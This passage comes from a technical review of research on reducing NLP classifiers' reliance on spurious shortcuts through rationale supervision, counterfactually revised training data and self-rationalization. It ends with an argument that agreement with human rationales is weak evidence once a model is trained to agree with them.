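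The advantage also depended on the loss function. With a loss that only requires marked words to rank above unmarked ones, DeBERTa scored 0.71 on the reversed reviews with human rationales and 0.74 with random words (at 25%). With mean squared error, its scores for human and random words were identical in all nine columns of the paper's table, which suggests either a duplicated row or a loss term with almost no effect.

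SHAP did not register the improvement on reversed reviews either. These two results look contradictory, but they can both be true because they measure different things. Suppose a review has 20 marked words and 280 other tokens, 14 of them planted punctuation marks. If the marks dropped from above every rationale word to below every one, the SHAP measure would rise by only

$$\frac{14}{280} = 0.05$$

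Even a complete loss of the shortcut would barely show, and BERT's loss was partial.

A classifier's predicted label can also change while its ranking of words stays the same. If reversed punctuation adds 3.0 points to the wrong label and the sentiment words add 2.5 to the right one, the classifier is wrong. If those totals become 2.7 and 2.8, it is right, even though the words may still rank in the same order. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that the change in the decision process was subtle, that SHAP cannot detect such changes, or both.

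Ren and Xiong (2023) report a more favourable result in *HuaSLIM*. Their method, which includes an attention loss, raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 61.5% to 70.1%. Most of that gain came from other parts of the method. Accuracy was still 68.9% without the attention loss, but it fell to 64.2% without a step that softens the training targets for suspicious examples. The attention loss contributed more on one set of question pairs designed to defeat reliance on word overlap, where removing it lowered accuracy from 52.7% to 46.4%. The "human attention" used in training also came from a program that simulates how long readers look at each word, not from human rationales. In the film-review comparison by Eberle and colleagues, reading times agreed only modestly with the words people marked.

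### Whether better rationales teach more

Training on rationales may work only when the rationales contain enough information. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) tested this in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, using DeYoung and colleagues' sufficiency measure, on which a value near zero should indicate an informative rationale. They fine-tuned four models of 110 to 160 million parameters on 14 versions of six datasets, with and without an attention loss, and divided the F1 score with the loss by the score without it.

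The average ratio was above 1 in 27 of the 56 combinations. The improvement was consistent across training runs in about ten of them, five of which involved BERT.

In one task, the models had to decide whether a sentence contains an argument about a topic such as the minimum wage. BERT's ratio was 1.01 when the test sentences covered the same topics as the training sentences, and 1.14 when they covered new ones. A classifier that recognises arguments by their topic words would do well on familiar topics and badly on new ones, so one would expect this difference if the rationales had weakened such a shortcut. ModernBERT, a newer model of the same type, had a ratio of 1.01 on familiar topics and no gain on new ones, and the other two models gained on neither. Kamp and colleagues did not try random words, so noise could also explain some of BERT's gain.

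Sufficiency did not predict which datasets would benefit. For BERT, sufficiency and improvement had a correlation of −0.49, which was in the expected direction but not significant with only six datasets (p = 0.33). The other models showed weak correlations or none.

For individual texts, the relationship was reversed. Classifiers were usually more accurate on the texts where removing the context lowered the label's probability most. In the argument task with new topics, BERT trained on rationales was 62 percentage points more accurate on the tenth of texts with the largest drop than on the tenth with the smallest. Kamp and colleagues interpret sufficiency as a measure of the context's influence, not of the rationale's quality.

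Part of this pattern may follow from the definition of sufficiency, $P(\text{full text}) - P(\text{rationale})$. If $P$ is the probability of the correct label, as in the paper's illustration, a sufficiency of 0.8 requires a probability of at least 0.8 on the full text, so the classifier must be right, while a sufficiency of −0.8 requires a probability of at most 0.2, so it must be wrong. Texts at the two extremes would then differ in accuracy regardless of what the rationales contained.

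For hate speech, rationales that combined every word marked by any annotator mostly gave better results than rationales limited to the words all annotators had marked.

### Revising texts so that the label changes

Instead of highlighting the evidence for a label, people can rewrite it. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik and colleagues (2019) paid crowd workers to revise film reviews and SNLI sentence pairs. They asked the workers to make a different label correct, keep the text coherent, and avoid unnecessary changes.

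The method has workers revise each review to reverse its label, which weakens spurious correlations between the label and the words they leave unchanged. Nobody needs to suspect those words beforehand. If "horror" occurs in 100 negative reviews and 50 positive ones, and every revision keeps the word, the revised copies add 100 positive reviews and 50 negative ones. "Horror" then occurs in 150 of each and no longer predicts the label.

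BERT trained on 3,400 reviews, half of them revised, correctly classified 88.5% of original test reviews and 95.1% of revised ones. When trained on 3,400 original reviews, it scored 90.2% and 86.1%. The high score on revised reviews partly reflects training on the same editors' style, since BERT could tell an original from a revision 77.3% of the time. Reviews from other sources are a fairer test, and training with revisions also raised accuracy on these, from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews.

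In the SNLI data, the same hypothesis appeared with different premises and different labels, which made clues in the hypothesis alone less useful. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis scored 60.2% on SNLI's test set when trained on 8,300 original pairs, and 44.0% when trained on an equally large mixture of original and revised pairs. Always predicting the most common label would score 34.7%.

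Revision also has a drawback that highlighting lacks, because whatever the workers leave unchanged stops predicting the label, even if it is legitimate evidence. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) gives the example of a woman standing beside two children who are eating pizza. If every revision changes "eating" to "drinking", a classifier can learn to check only the verb and miss the contradiction when "two children" becomes "three children". Joshi and He prove for a simple linear classifier that revising too little of the legitimate evidence can be worse than revising nothing.

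RoBERTa had the same problem after training on 1,400 SNLI examples, half of them revised by inserting words. Its accuracy on test pairs revised the same way was 79.3%, compared with 74.9% after training on ordinary SNLI examples. On pairs revised by changing a negation, its accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 69.3% after ordinary training. Training on more types of revision improved accuracy on MNLI. The workers' revisions also strengthened SNLI's existing correlations between labels and both word overlap and negation.

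*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that adding counterfactual examples was no better than adding a similar amount of ordinary data, and sometimes made models less robust on challenge examples. One response is to allow larger changes to the original text. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) generated looser and more varied revisions of film reviews, which in some settings helped sentiment classifiers more than manual revisions did.

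### Training models to write their reasons

A third approach trains a model to produce a written reason along with its label. In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) trained six models of 140 to 774 million parameters this way, on SNLI and on commonsense questions. They measured robustness on HANS, revised SNLI pairs, and "hard" test examples where word-level correlations point to the wrong label.

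The effect depended on the amount of training data. Writing reasons raised the medium-sized GPT-2's accuracy on the hard examples by 3.6 points, from 47.6%, with 1,000 SNLI training examples, but lowered it by 1.4 points with 50,000. The smaller version of BART, another language model, lost 4.5 points with 10,000 examples. Larger models in the same family generally benefited more or lost less, but the results for commonsense questions were mixed.

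These models wrote the label before the reason, so the reason could not influence the label at test time, and any benefit had to come from training. The content of the reasons mattered. With 1,000 examples, genuine reasons raised the large BART's accuracy on hard SNLI examples by 2.0 points, while reasons shuffled between examples lowered it by 2.5. Both figures have standard errors of about a point or more.

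A model that writes a reason before the label can use that reason to choose the label. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to do this on 18 tasks, using reasons written by GPT-3.5. Accuracy rose by more than 40 points on each of four mathematics datasets but fell on 11 of the 18 tasks, even though the researchers kept only reasons that led to the correct answer. Replacing the reasons with blank sequences of the same length removed the harm, so the content of the reasons caused it, not their length.

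In 100 cases where only the model with reasons was wrong, the most common fault (57%) was illogical reasoning. Another 18% of the reasons made sense but missed the point, as when the model filed a technology company's postponed conference under business instead of technology. The study shows that written reasons can reduce accuracy, but Zhu and colleagues did not test for shortcuts, so it does not show that reasons reduce robustness. Calibration was better with reasons on 12 of the tasks, but a well-calibrated classifier can still depend on a shortcut.

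### Agreement as evidence after training

Agreement between a classifier's words and people's is informative only if a classifier with a shortcut is less likely to show it. Suppose that, before any training on rationales, 80% of sound classifiers agree well with people and 20% of shortcut classifiers do. For an auditor who starts at even odds, good agreement raises the probability that a classifier is sound to 80%. After training for agreement, the shares might be 95% and 90%. The same observation now gives

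$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.90} \approx 0.51$$

which is almost no evidence at all. The invented shares are not extreme, given how easily attention can move while the decision stays the same.

The same problem affects decision regions if a developer trains on fragments. Feng and colleagues' entropy training made classifiers less certain about reduced texts, and the reduced texts became longer. After similar training, a relation classifier could be uncertain when given only "He" and "NBC Entertainment" but still ignore the verb in complete sentences.

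A developer therefore needs a test that the training did not optimise for. The reversed reviews were such a test for the punctuation shortcut, and they showed both the improvement and how much of the shortcut remained. For a relation classifier trained to attend to "worked", the developer could use Klöser and colleagues' context-change test and have people check the new labels. If the classifier still predicts "employment" when the new sentence expresses another relation, its attention to the verb does not show that the shortcut is gone.
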